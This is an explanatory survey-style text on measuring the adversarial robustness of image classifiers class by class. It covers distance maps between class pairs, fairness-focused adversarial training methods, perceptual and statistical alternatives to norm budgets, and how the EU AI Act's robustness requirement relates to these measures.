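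A negative remainder in both directions is the best sign that the network treats two classes as similar, though a person might name a different similarity. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) suggest that image backgrounds may help explain why attacks flip predictions between certain classes. They could make the most vulnerable class more robust just by changing the background.

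The similarity between two classes is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the mean distance is larger in one direction than in the other. In a linear classifier with two classes, attacks in both directions cross the same plane, so any difference in mean distance comes from where the images lie relative to it. In the invented map, the distance from cat to car is 1.0 and from car to cat is 1.2, and the source and target effects account for the whole difference. If the distances still differ by direction after those effects are removed, the attack may be the cause, for instance because it can only brighten pixels.

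### Agreement with ordinary errors

A map of class pairs is most informative where it differs from the ordinary confusion matrix. Spearman's ρ measures how closely the two agree by correlating two rankings of the off-diagonal cells, one from shortest distance to longest and the other from most ordinary errors to fewest. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

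Suppose the invented network makes these errors per 1,000 unaltered images of each class:

| Source class | As cat | As dog | As car | As truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 120 | 6 | 8 |
| Dog | 90 | – | 3 | 5 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | – | 30 |
| Truck | 4 | 1 | 40 | – |

The rank correlation with the distances is 0.94, but the remainders identify the most frequent confusions even better. The four cells with the most errors are the only four with negative remainders, whereas ranking by raw distance puts cat–truck ahead of both car–truck and truck–car.

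The usual significance test for ρ does not apply, because cells in the same row or column are not independent. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the class names of one matrix, rows and columns together, and counting how often the shuffled matrix agrees with the other as well as the real one does. Four classes have only 24 orders, so even a perfect result can't have a p-value below 4%. Ten classes have 3.6 million orders, which allows much smaller p-values.

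A high correlation means that attacks mostly exaggerate confusions the network already has. A low one can mean that the attack finds boundaries that ordinary images rarely cross, or that the network makes too few errors to rank the class pairs. The MNIST network of Papernot and colleagues made only 59 errors on 10,000 test images, so at least 31 of the 90 off-diagonal cells in its confusion matrix are empty, and only a distance map can rank those pairs.

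Tian and colleagues drew confusion matrices for adversarially trained networks under PGD attacks on six datasets. The matrices were roughly symmetric, and the classes most often confused usually had similar shapes or belonged to the same broad group. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the networks often mistook 6 for 8 and 8 for 6. On STL-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, they classified almost no dogs as trucks. These results fit the idea that attacks tend to push images into classes that look similar, although the matrices count errors at one attack budget and don't measure distances.

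### Distances measured class by class

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) measured distances with DeepFool and the ℓ2 version of CW. Their data included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes in 20 groups), and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. On UTKFace the networks predicted people's age groups, a task that Nanda and colleagues call flawed.

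They drew a robustness curve for each class, and for the faces also for groups by gender or ethnicity. They then compared the area under each group's curve with the area for all other images:

σ = (area for the group − area for the rest) / area for the rest.

Each area is again a mean distance. In the log of cats, dogs and trucks, the mean is 0.29 for cats and 0.83 for the other images, so σ is −0.65 for cats. For trucks, σ is +1.39. Because σ is a ratio, it can be used to compare datasets whose distances differ in scale.

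To check the attacks, Nanda and colleagues computed exact distances for a linear classifier. Each attack matched the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases (83%). This agreement is lower than one might expect, since DeepFool's formula is exact for linear classifiers apart from the pixel limits. A small error can change the sign of σ when it is near zero, which may explain some of the disagreements. On five deep networks, the two attacks agreed with each other in 708 of 755 cases, but both follow gradients and could make the same mistakes.

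On UTKFace, the age group 0–15 was more robust than average in every network, and the group 40–60 was less robust. Other groups, such as 15–25 and over 60, were more robust in some networks and less robust in others. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the network affect these differences.

The differences also appeared early. After one pass through the training data, σ under DeepFool already had its final sign in 637 of the 755 cases. But these networks had already been trained on ImageNet. A small network trained on UTKFace from scratch showed almost no differences after its first pass, so the early pattern probably came from the ImageNet training.

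All these distances are untargeted, so they describe how easy a class is to leave and not which class the attack reaches.

### Accuracy by class at a fixed budget

Most studies of single classes report robust accuracy instead of distance, so the gap between classes depends on the budget. In the log of cats, dogs and trucks, the gap between the most and least robust class is 25 percentage points at a budget of 0.1, 75 points at 0.5 and zero at 1.2, all computed from the same distances.

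Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, wrote down their experimental plan before running it. They measured how far each class's accuracy lay above or below a network's average, then compared these patterns between networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. On unaltered images, the similarity between networks of different designs was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser or other training settings left the similarity above 0.97. On MNIST, the similarity between two networks was only 0.64, perhaps because the networks made few errors to compare.

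Adversarial training left the pattern much the same but usually widened the differences between classes. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks agreed with one another at 0.92 or more.

In 2021, Tian and colleagues reported that the largest gaps under PGD were 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 80 points on ImageNet. The gap on MNIST was only 6 points, but the network withstood more than 95% of attacks, which left little room for a gap. A larger attack budget might have shown a wider one.

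Their CIFAR-10 results also show that a weak attack can distort the comparison between classes. HE, one of the defences they tested, looked clearly better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD. They then multiplied the logits by 50 before computing the attack's loss, which produced a stronger attack on HE:

| Class | Adversarial training, PGD | HE, PGD | HE, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
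| Automobile | 71.6% | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 70.5% | 66.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 51.5% | 41.6% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 34.5% | 17.6% |
| All ten classes | 52.1% | 60.7% | 50.4% |

Deer lost 25 points, while horse lost fewer than 4. A map made with the weaker attack would have placed deer much too far from the other classes. However, the order of the classes is more stable than the values. By these figures, the rank correlation between the two networks under PGD is 0.87 across the ten classes.

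More recent results support the basic pattern. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 22 RobustBench networks class by class without attacking them. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dog in the other four. In those four, cat scored within 0.015 of dog, so the order of the two is uncertain.

Shah and colleagues describe their score as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 distance, but it is a multiple of the network's lead in confidence for the true class. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes this lead, and so the score, without moving any decision boundary or changing the true distance. It is therefore safer to interpret the scores as confidence by class.

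They also report that more robust networks treat their classes less equally, but this depends on how one measures inequality. In their CIFAR-10 results, the rank correlation between a network's average score and the gap between its best and worst class is 0.90. With the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, the correlation is −0.81. One weak network scores 0.024 on its worst class and 0.258 on its best, a gap of 0.23 and a ratio of 11. The network with the highest average scores 0.335 and 0.654, a wider gap of 0.32 but a ratio of only 2.

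The pattern on CIFAR-10 does not hold for every task. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests networks that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. It reports no order of classes that holds across datasets and networks. It also warns that a low attack success rate does not establish robustness if the class is rare or if the network hardly recognises it even without an attack.

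Average results for vision-language models, which match images with text descriptions, can hide differences between classes. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that a defence for CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, produced an average gain of 6.7% under PGD on ImageNet and its variants. This figure doesn't show whether the weakest classes benefited.

### Predicting the targets without an attack

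If attacks push images toward similar classes, the distances between classes inside the network should predict which class an attacked image ends up in. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* tested this idea with four distance measures. The best was the hopping distance, which connects each image to its nearest neighbours and counts the steps needed to reach another class. The method gives nearby classes a higher probability of being the target, adds up these probabilities over all source classes, and picks the classes with the highest totals as the most likely targets overall.

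Naming four of the ten classes gave an accuracy of 99.9% and 94.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks, but only 55.3% on MNIST and 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. If errors were spread evenly over the ten classes, naming any four would give 40%, so the MNIST result is only modestly better.

The high CIFAR-10 figures are also hard to interpret because the attack was the single-step fast gradient sign method, which does not search for the nearest boundary and can push many images into the same few classes. The figures may therefore reflect target effects rather than similarity between pairs of classes. A better test would use minimum-norm attacks and check whether hopping distances predict the remainders better than the ordinary confusion matrix does.

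### Why some classes are weaker

The simplest explanation for a weak class is that a similar class lies nearby. Benz and colleagues suggested this for cats and dogs, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested it in *DAFA*. They trained one network on cats and four other animals from CIFAR-10, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the others were animals, and the highest when they were not. The cat images were the same both times, so their own variety or difficulty can't explain the change.

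Lee and colleagues also found that, across all ten classes, robust accuracy rises with a class's average distance from the others but shows no clear relation to the variance within the class. This is weaker evidence than the regrouping test because both the distances and the accuracies come from networks trained in the same way on the same data.

Earlier theoretical work had instead blamed unequal spread. An example with one input variable shows how spread and distance interact. Class A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, class B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. The classifier assigns values below a threshold to A and values above it to B.

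| Threshold | Accuracy measured | Class A | Class B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66, best without an attack | Unaltered inputs | 95.1% | 87.9% | 7 points |
| 2.24, best when each input can move by 1 | Unaltered inputs | 98.7% | 81.1% | 18 points |
| 2.24, best when each input can move by 1 | Robust accuracy | 89.2% | 64.8% | 24 points |

Training for robustness moves the threshold towards B, the wider class, so B loses accuracy even without an attack. If the mean of B were 6 instead of 4, the gap in robust accuracy between the classes would be only 7 points. Lee and colleagues prove that, in general, for two normal distributions with unequal spread, this gap shrinks as the classes move apart.

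If the two classes in this example have equal spreads, there is no gap between them at any distance, because closeness affects both equally. With three classes in a row, the middle one has a neighbour on each side and is weaker than the others even if all three have the same spread. The regrouping test on cats is therefore better evidence for the effect of similarity than the two-class theorem is.

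Another cause is class imbalance, which *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses. The analysis assumes a linear classifier, unlimited data, and two normally distributed classes with different means and the same covariance, one of which is R times as common as the other. It studies accuracy on unaltered inputs, so the result concerns how robust training affects ordinary accuracy, not how robust each class becomes.

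Under these assumptions, robust training has two effects:

- It changes the direction of the boundary, which generally lowers the accuracy of both classes.
- It gives more weight to how common each class is, which moves the boundary towards the rarer class.

In one of their examples, each input has 4 strong features with means of ±1 and 48 weak ones with means of ±0.5, all with a variance of 1. The attacker can change each feature by 0.75, which is enough to flip the sign of the weak features' means, so the robust classifier ignores them. The strong features keep an effective mean of only ±0.25, which makes the classes hard to separate and the more common class the better guess. With R = 7.4, the standard classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of the inputs in either class. The robust classifier misclassifies 50% of the rarer class and fewer than 0.1% of the more common one.

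With R = 1, the robust classifier's error would be 2.3% for both classes. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so this mechanism can't explain why cats are weak there. It could matter a great deal for data with rare classes. Hu and colleagues also show that imbalance acts differently when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

Adversarial training seems to amplify these differences more than it creates them. Benz and colleagues found much the same weak classes in networks with standard training, and Nanda and colleagues found differences in distance without any adversarial training. Similarity between classes is the best-supported explanation for CIFAR-10, but it may not be the only one. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) notes that the robust accuracies of the classes form two clusters under adversarial training, and leaves the cause to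 future work.

### Training that protects weak classes

Several training methods are designed to help the weakest class. FRL adjusts the weight and attack budget of each class according to its accuracy, and WAT optimises for the worst class directly. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) also describes a method that penalises the variance of the error across classes.

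*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) introduces BAT, which balances source and target classes separately. It varies the strength of the attack so that each source class takes a similar number of steps to break, and it pushes the adversarial examples towards an even distribution over all target classes.

DAFA, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses a class-pair map during training. After 70 rounds of ordinary adversarial training, it computes pᵢ(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j for attacked images of class i. For every pair, it then moves weight from the easier class j to the harder class i by

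λ · pᵢ(j) · pⱼ(j),

where λ sets the overall strength. Suppose the network gives cats an average probability of 0.4 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.02 for truck, and gives the correct class 0.5 for dogs and 0.8 for trucks. With λ = 1, cat takes 0.125 from dog and 0.016 from truck. All weights start at 1, so cat ends at 1.141 if we ignore the other classes. The weight multiplies both the class's loss and its attack budget, so training at 8/255 would use about 9.1/255 for cats. Dogs give up eight times as much as trucks because they are the class that cats turn into.

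Lee and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, adding each to TRADES:

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 82.0% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| FRL | 83.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| WAT | 81.0% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| CFA | 79.8% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

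A small drop in the average can hide larger losses in individual classes. With DAFA, the average fell by 0.75 points, a total of 7.5 points over the ten classes, while the weakest class gained 9.2. The other nine therefore lost about 17 points in total, or nearly 2 points each on average. The same calculation for WAT gives an average loss of nearly 5 points each.

CFA raised robust accuracy both on average and for the weakest class, but lost 2 points on unaltered images. It also averages the network's weights during training, which may explain part of its advantage. When Lee and colleagues added weight averaging to DAFA, its average robust accuracy became comparable to CFA's, and its accuracy on the weakest class remained clearly higher.

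These gains are much less convincing on CIFAR-100, where DAFA raised the weakest class from 1.3% to 2.3%. That dataset has 100 test images per class, so the improvement equals one image. The results also come from DAFA's designers, although they used the original code for the other methods.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found a more general problem with reweighting. The class with the lowest robust accuracy on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images, so methods that adjust weights based on training performance can protect the wrong class. In the paper's tests, FRL and a similar method, FAAL, made the mismatch worse.

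Jin and colleagues instead penalise the whole confusion matrix under attack, which has one column per true class and zeros on the diagonal. The largest column sum is the error of the weakest class. They prove an upper limit on this error for new images. The limit depends partly on the spectral norm of the matrix for the training images, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They then train the network to reduce this norm, without singling out any class. They report better worst-class accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

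However, the norm can differ from the worst-class error because it also depends on how a class's errors are distributed. Suppose a network under attack misclassifies 40% of cats and makes no other errors. If it labels all of these cats as dogs, the norm is 0.4. If it spreads them evenly over four wrong classes, the norm is only 0.2. Training could therefore lower the penalty by scattering a class's errors instead of preventing them. Comparing class-pair maps from before and after training would reveal this, because the errors in the cat row would spread out while their total stayed the same.

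## What a minimal distance leaves out

Even if every distance in a curve or map is exact, we don't know whether people would notice the smallest successful change, how common errors are among changes of similar size, or how much harm an error would do. If the change is large, the image may now show something else, so the network's new label may be correct.

### Changes of equal size that look different

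Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read digits altered by their saliency-map attack. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On unaltered digits, 95.3% of the answers were right. In the main test, 184 people judged 1,707 digits with varying numbers of altered pixels. They named the right digit about 90% of the time when the attack had altered less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% of the time above that.

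When the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.7 instead of the full 1, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals. With weaker changes, the attack has to alter more pixels, so the ℓ0 distance goes up even though the digit becomes easier to read.

Attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget can also differ in how visible they are. In a test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because each person had to pick half the images, the average had to be 50%. The percentages therefore measure the attacks' relative visibility, not how often people would notice them in ordinary use.

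Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, trace the problem to the norm, which measures the size of a change but not its direction. They changed a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The photograph still showed a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of a different object.

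They propose a score that depends on direction. For an image x, they take up to 50 training images from every other class. Each such image x̃ gives an "unsafe" direction u, the unit vector from x to x̃. The score of a change δ is the largest value of

max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂)

over all these directions. Take x = (0.1, 0.1) and a single image of another class at (0.9, 0.1). The change (0.4, 0) goes halfway there and scores 1, while (0, 0.4) has the same size in every norm and scores 0.

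For the rose hip, the saturation change scored 0.38, noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and the fourth change 3.16. The scores rank the changes correctly, but the limit of 1 suggested by the theory would exclude the motion blur, which is harmless. The factor of ½ is only a guess at where the true boundary lies.

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested six ImageNet networks by projecting AutoAttack's ℓ∞ changes of 16/255 onto the changes allowed under their score. The accuracy of one network, XCiT-L12, rose from 4% to 17%, moving it from last place to fifth. Some of that rise may come from a weaker attack, because AutoAttack did not search within the allowed set from the start.

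Another option is a perceptual distance computed by a trained network, such as LPIPS. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), adversarial changes of 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006. LPIPS can therefore compare an attack with a harmless crop. ℓ∞ does this badly because a crop can turn a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white. But *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) warns that a lower score on such a measure is not evidence that people can't see the change. Muthukumar and colleagues note that attacks can also fool these measures.

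Norms are still useful because anyone can compute them exactly and repeat the measurement. With a learned distance, a classifier's measured robustness would also depend on the weaknesses of the network that computes the distance.

### When the true label changes

The usual budgets rest on the assumption that no permitted change alters the true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 digits, they looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

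| Change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |

In ℓ0, the successful changes altered fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack's average of 32. A person can turn a 3 into a 5 by changing the right 26 pixels, so a network that still labels the changed image a 3 is wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues found such mistakes in a network with a certified defence. The network was proven to keep the correct original label on 87% of the test digits under every ℓ∞ change up to 0.4, even if the change made people see a different digit. On the 100 automatically generated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

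The smallest change that gives x a new true label has size ε\*(x), and a perfect classifier has a minimal distance of exactly ε\*(x). If ε\*(x) is 0.3, a network with a minimal distance of 0.25 can be made to misclassify x by a change too small to alter its true label. A network with a distance of 0.5 keeps its original prediction even after a change of size 0.3 has made that prediction wrong. The second network scores higher on the robustness curve, although both make errors. In the MNIST tests, networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on the relabelled images.

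No simple change to the norm will remove this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any image, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

Even at the standard budget, an attack may change some colour photographs so much that people can no longer label them correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly,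 or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and leaving them out raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

The three people averaged 90.46% over the whole test set, assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. This figure isn't human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network, not them. The estimate of 727 is also rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and their accuracy was only about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions of these images, so some of the 727 were probably hard to recognise before the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar but informal evidence from a lecture audience that, given a short list of classes, agreed with a network that an altered house was a road.

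The objection applies much more to long distances than to short ones. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Siedel and colleagues had an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.0052, about a sixth of 8/255. Very few images should change their true label with changes that small, so a short distance is still good evidence of a real error, but a long one is weaker evidence that the classifier is good. It makes sense to show people a sample of altered images at several budgets and end the curve where the viewers begin to disagree with the original labels.

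### The nearest error and the frequency of errors

Two inputs can have the same minimal distance even if much more of the space around one of them is misclassified. For inputs with two values, all changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.5 form a disc around the input. Suppose the first input is 0.2 from a straight boundary and everything beyond the boundary belongs to the wrong class. The wrong class then covers 25% of the disc. Around the second input, the wrong class is only a strip 0.01 wide that runs outwards from a distance of 0.2 to the edge of the disc, covering 0.4% of it. Both minimal distances are 0.2, but a random change from within the disc causes an error 66 times as often for the first input.

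Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, make this objection and estimate the probability of an error instead. Simple sampling is hopeless when that probability is, say, one in a billion, so they split the problem into easier steps:

1. Draw thousands of random changes and compute the gap between the true class and the best wrong class for each.
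2. Keep the 10% with the smallest gap, and use the largest gap among them as the new limit.
3. Copy the survivors until the sample has its original size, then move each copy at random without letting its gap rise above the limit.
4. Repeat until the limit reaches zero, where the answer is wrong.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If six rounds pass before the limit reaches zero, and 40% of the points in the last sample are errors, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million.

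The method was tested on a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties, of which exact solvers had shown that 172 could fail. It found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Simple sampling with 10 billion points took about three minutes per property and missed eight. Another test tracked a network on MNIST during robust training with changes of up to 0.1. Errors under random changes of up to 0.2 became rarer as training went on, but errors under random changes of up to 0.3 became more common from about the twentieth round.

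For a flat boundary, the minimal distance determines how often Gaussian noise causes an error. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every input value and the boundary is an ℓ2 distance d away, the probability of an error is Φ(−d/σ), ignoring limits on pixel values. With σ = 0.05, that is 2.3% at a distance of 0.1 and 0.003% at 0.2. The error frequency adds information only to the extent that the boundary bends or has spikes.

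Webb and colleagues concede that frequency is the wrong measure when an effective adversary chooses the input. Such an adversary may find a thin strip of misclassified inputs that random sampling misses. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that worst-case measures such as the average minimal distance are hard to justify for a classifier as a whole, since perfect robustness on every input is rarely achievable. The criticism is fair for a pass-or-fail test, but a robustness curve can compare networks even when none is perfectly robust.

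### Noise, blur, patches and rotations

Random noise is the simplest disturbance with no attacker behind it. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 229 networks under both noise and attacks. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for one architecture. The noise changes every value in an image by a random amount up to the stated limit. The last two columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

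| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| Random noise | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| ALP | 48.4% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| CLP | 49.1% | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| PGD | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The standard network withstands noise well for a network that fails every AutoAttack test. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise of up to 0.03 per value typically has an ℓ2 length of 0.96, more than six times the average minimal distance that Siedel and colleagues' attacks found on their own standard network.

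Adversarial training (ALP, CLP and PGD in the table) improves both kinds of robustness, as does AT-PR, which also trains on adversarial examples but is designed to reduce errors under noise. Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues compare in detail, the rank correlation between AutoAttack accuracy and accuracy under noise of up to 0.12 is 0.41, but it is −0.68 among the seven networks with an AutoAttack accuracy above zero. With only seven networks, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten, and their accuracies under noise differ by little more than two points. Still, if noise is the real concern, these figures give no reason to choose between two robust networks by their attack results. The figures also compare accuracies at fixed budgets, so they are only indirect evidence about distances.

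Other natural disturbances are much larger than the perturbations on a typical curve. Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet images. Many of these corruptions had an average ℓ∞ size as large as the difference between two photographs of different classes, although people could still recognise the object. A curve that ends at 16/255 doesn't cover such changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large ones that keep the label.

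Rotations and shifts are an extreme case. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel changes every value by 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, this is the largest possible change in every norm, but the picture still shows stripes.

A minimal distance does rule out errors from any kind of disturbance smaller than that distance. If an image has an exact ℓ2 distance of 0.6, no blur, rotation or sticker that changes it by less than 0.6 in ℓ2 can cause an error. In ℓ0, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels alters at most 75 colour values, so an image with a distance above 75 is safe from every such patch. But an image with an ℓ0 distance of 20 may also withstand all these patches, because the 20 values may be too scattered for one patch to cover.

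Real attackers also have goals that no norm measures. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to fool a classifier cares whether it works from several angles and whether anyone removes it.

### Errors that cost more than others

A class-pair map weights every confusion equally, even though some are more serious than others. Suppose the invented network for cats, dogs and trucks controls a camera that warns pedestrians of approaching trucks. We might give missing a truck a severity of 10, a false alarm 4, and confusing a cat with a dog 1. One simple way to combine severity and vulnerability is to divide each mean distance by the severity, so a low value marks an urgent pair.

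| Source and target | Mean distance | Rank by distance | Cost | Distance / cost | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to cat | 1.06 | 4 | 10 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Truck to dog | 1.40 to 1.55 | 6 | 10 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 2 |
| Cat to truck | 1.00 | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Dog to truck | 1.10 | 5 | 4 | 0.28 | 4 |
| Cat to dog | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 5 |
| Dog to cat | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 6 |

The two most vulnerable pairs drop to the bottom, and the pair with the longest distance rises to second place. Dividing by cost assumes that doubling the cost matters as much as halving the distance, which is hard to defend in general.

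A cost curve avoids this assumption. For each budget, it takes the highest-cost error an attacker can cause on each image and averages those costs over the images. In the log of twelve images, the average cost is 0.33 at a budget of 0.5 and at least 2.5 at a budget of 1.0. The number of errors rises only from four to nine, but at the larger budget the attacker can hide a truck and cause four false alarms.

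Muthukumar and colleagues weight their score similarly. They use WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to measure how different two classes are, and demand less stability between similar ones. Confusing an English foxhound with an Irish wolfhound counts for less than confusing it with a fire truck. The weighting hardly changed the results for their six networks, and they conclude that the networks tell distant classes apart no better than similar ones. The test may be too weak to support this conclusion. The weighting only removes changes from the permitted set, so the true robust accuracy can't fall, yet the measured accuracy of the best network fell from 32% to 31%.

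A minimal distance depends only on the network and the images, so it doesn't measure how serious a misclassification is, which depends on the application. Publishing the distances without weights is therefore reasonable, because developers of a pedestrian-warning system and of a photo album can each apply their own weights to the same map.

### Text and language models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. In the curves for spam filters, distance was the number of altered words, which works because the sender decides whether the message still serves its purpose. For most other texts, that number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing one word turns "The patient has no fever" into "The patient has a fever", which means the opposite. Changing the original to "The patient does not have a fever" preserves its meaning but requires replacing two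 words and adding two.

One could count word replacements, allowing only those from a list of synonyms. The distance would then depend on the list, and adding synonyms to it could never make a network look more robust. Language models convert each word or part of a word into a vector, so an ℓ2 distance between vectors is easy to compute and suits attacks that use gradients. But most points between two vectors don't correspond to any word, so the nearest misclassified input may not be text that anyone could type.

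Unlike a classifier, a language model can also phrase a correct answer in many ways, so someone has to decide which answers count as wrong before anyone can measure the distance to a boundary.

Recent work on vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can avoid the first difficulty by altering the image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tests ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* uses budgets of 8 and 16 in its tests with people. Both papers use fixed-budget attacks in a norm taken from image classification, and neither provides a distance for text.

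### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Siedel and colleagues point out that resistance to adversarial inputs falls under both robustness and cybersecurity. The article does not prescribe a metric, a norm or a budget. The Act encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but in 2024 Siedel and colleagues wrote that robustness still lacked standardised, widely applicable ones.

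An amendment has since postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). A company can use minimal distances as part of its evidence, but it has to justify the norm, the range of budgets and the severity it assigns to each error for its own product.
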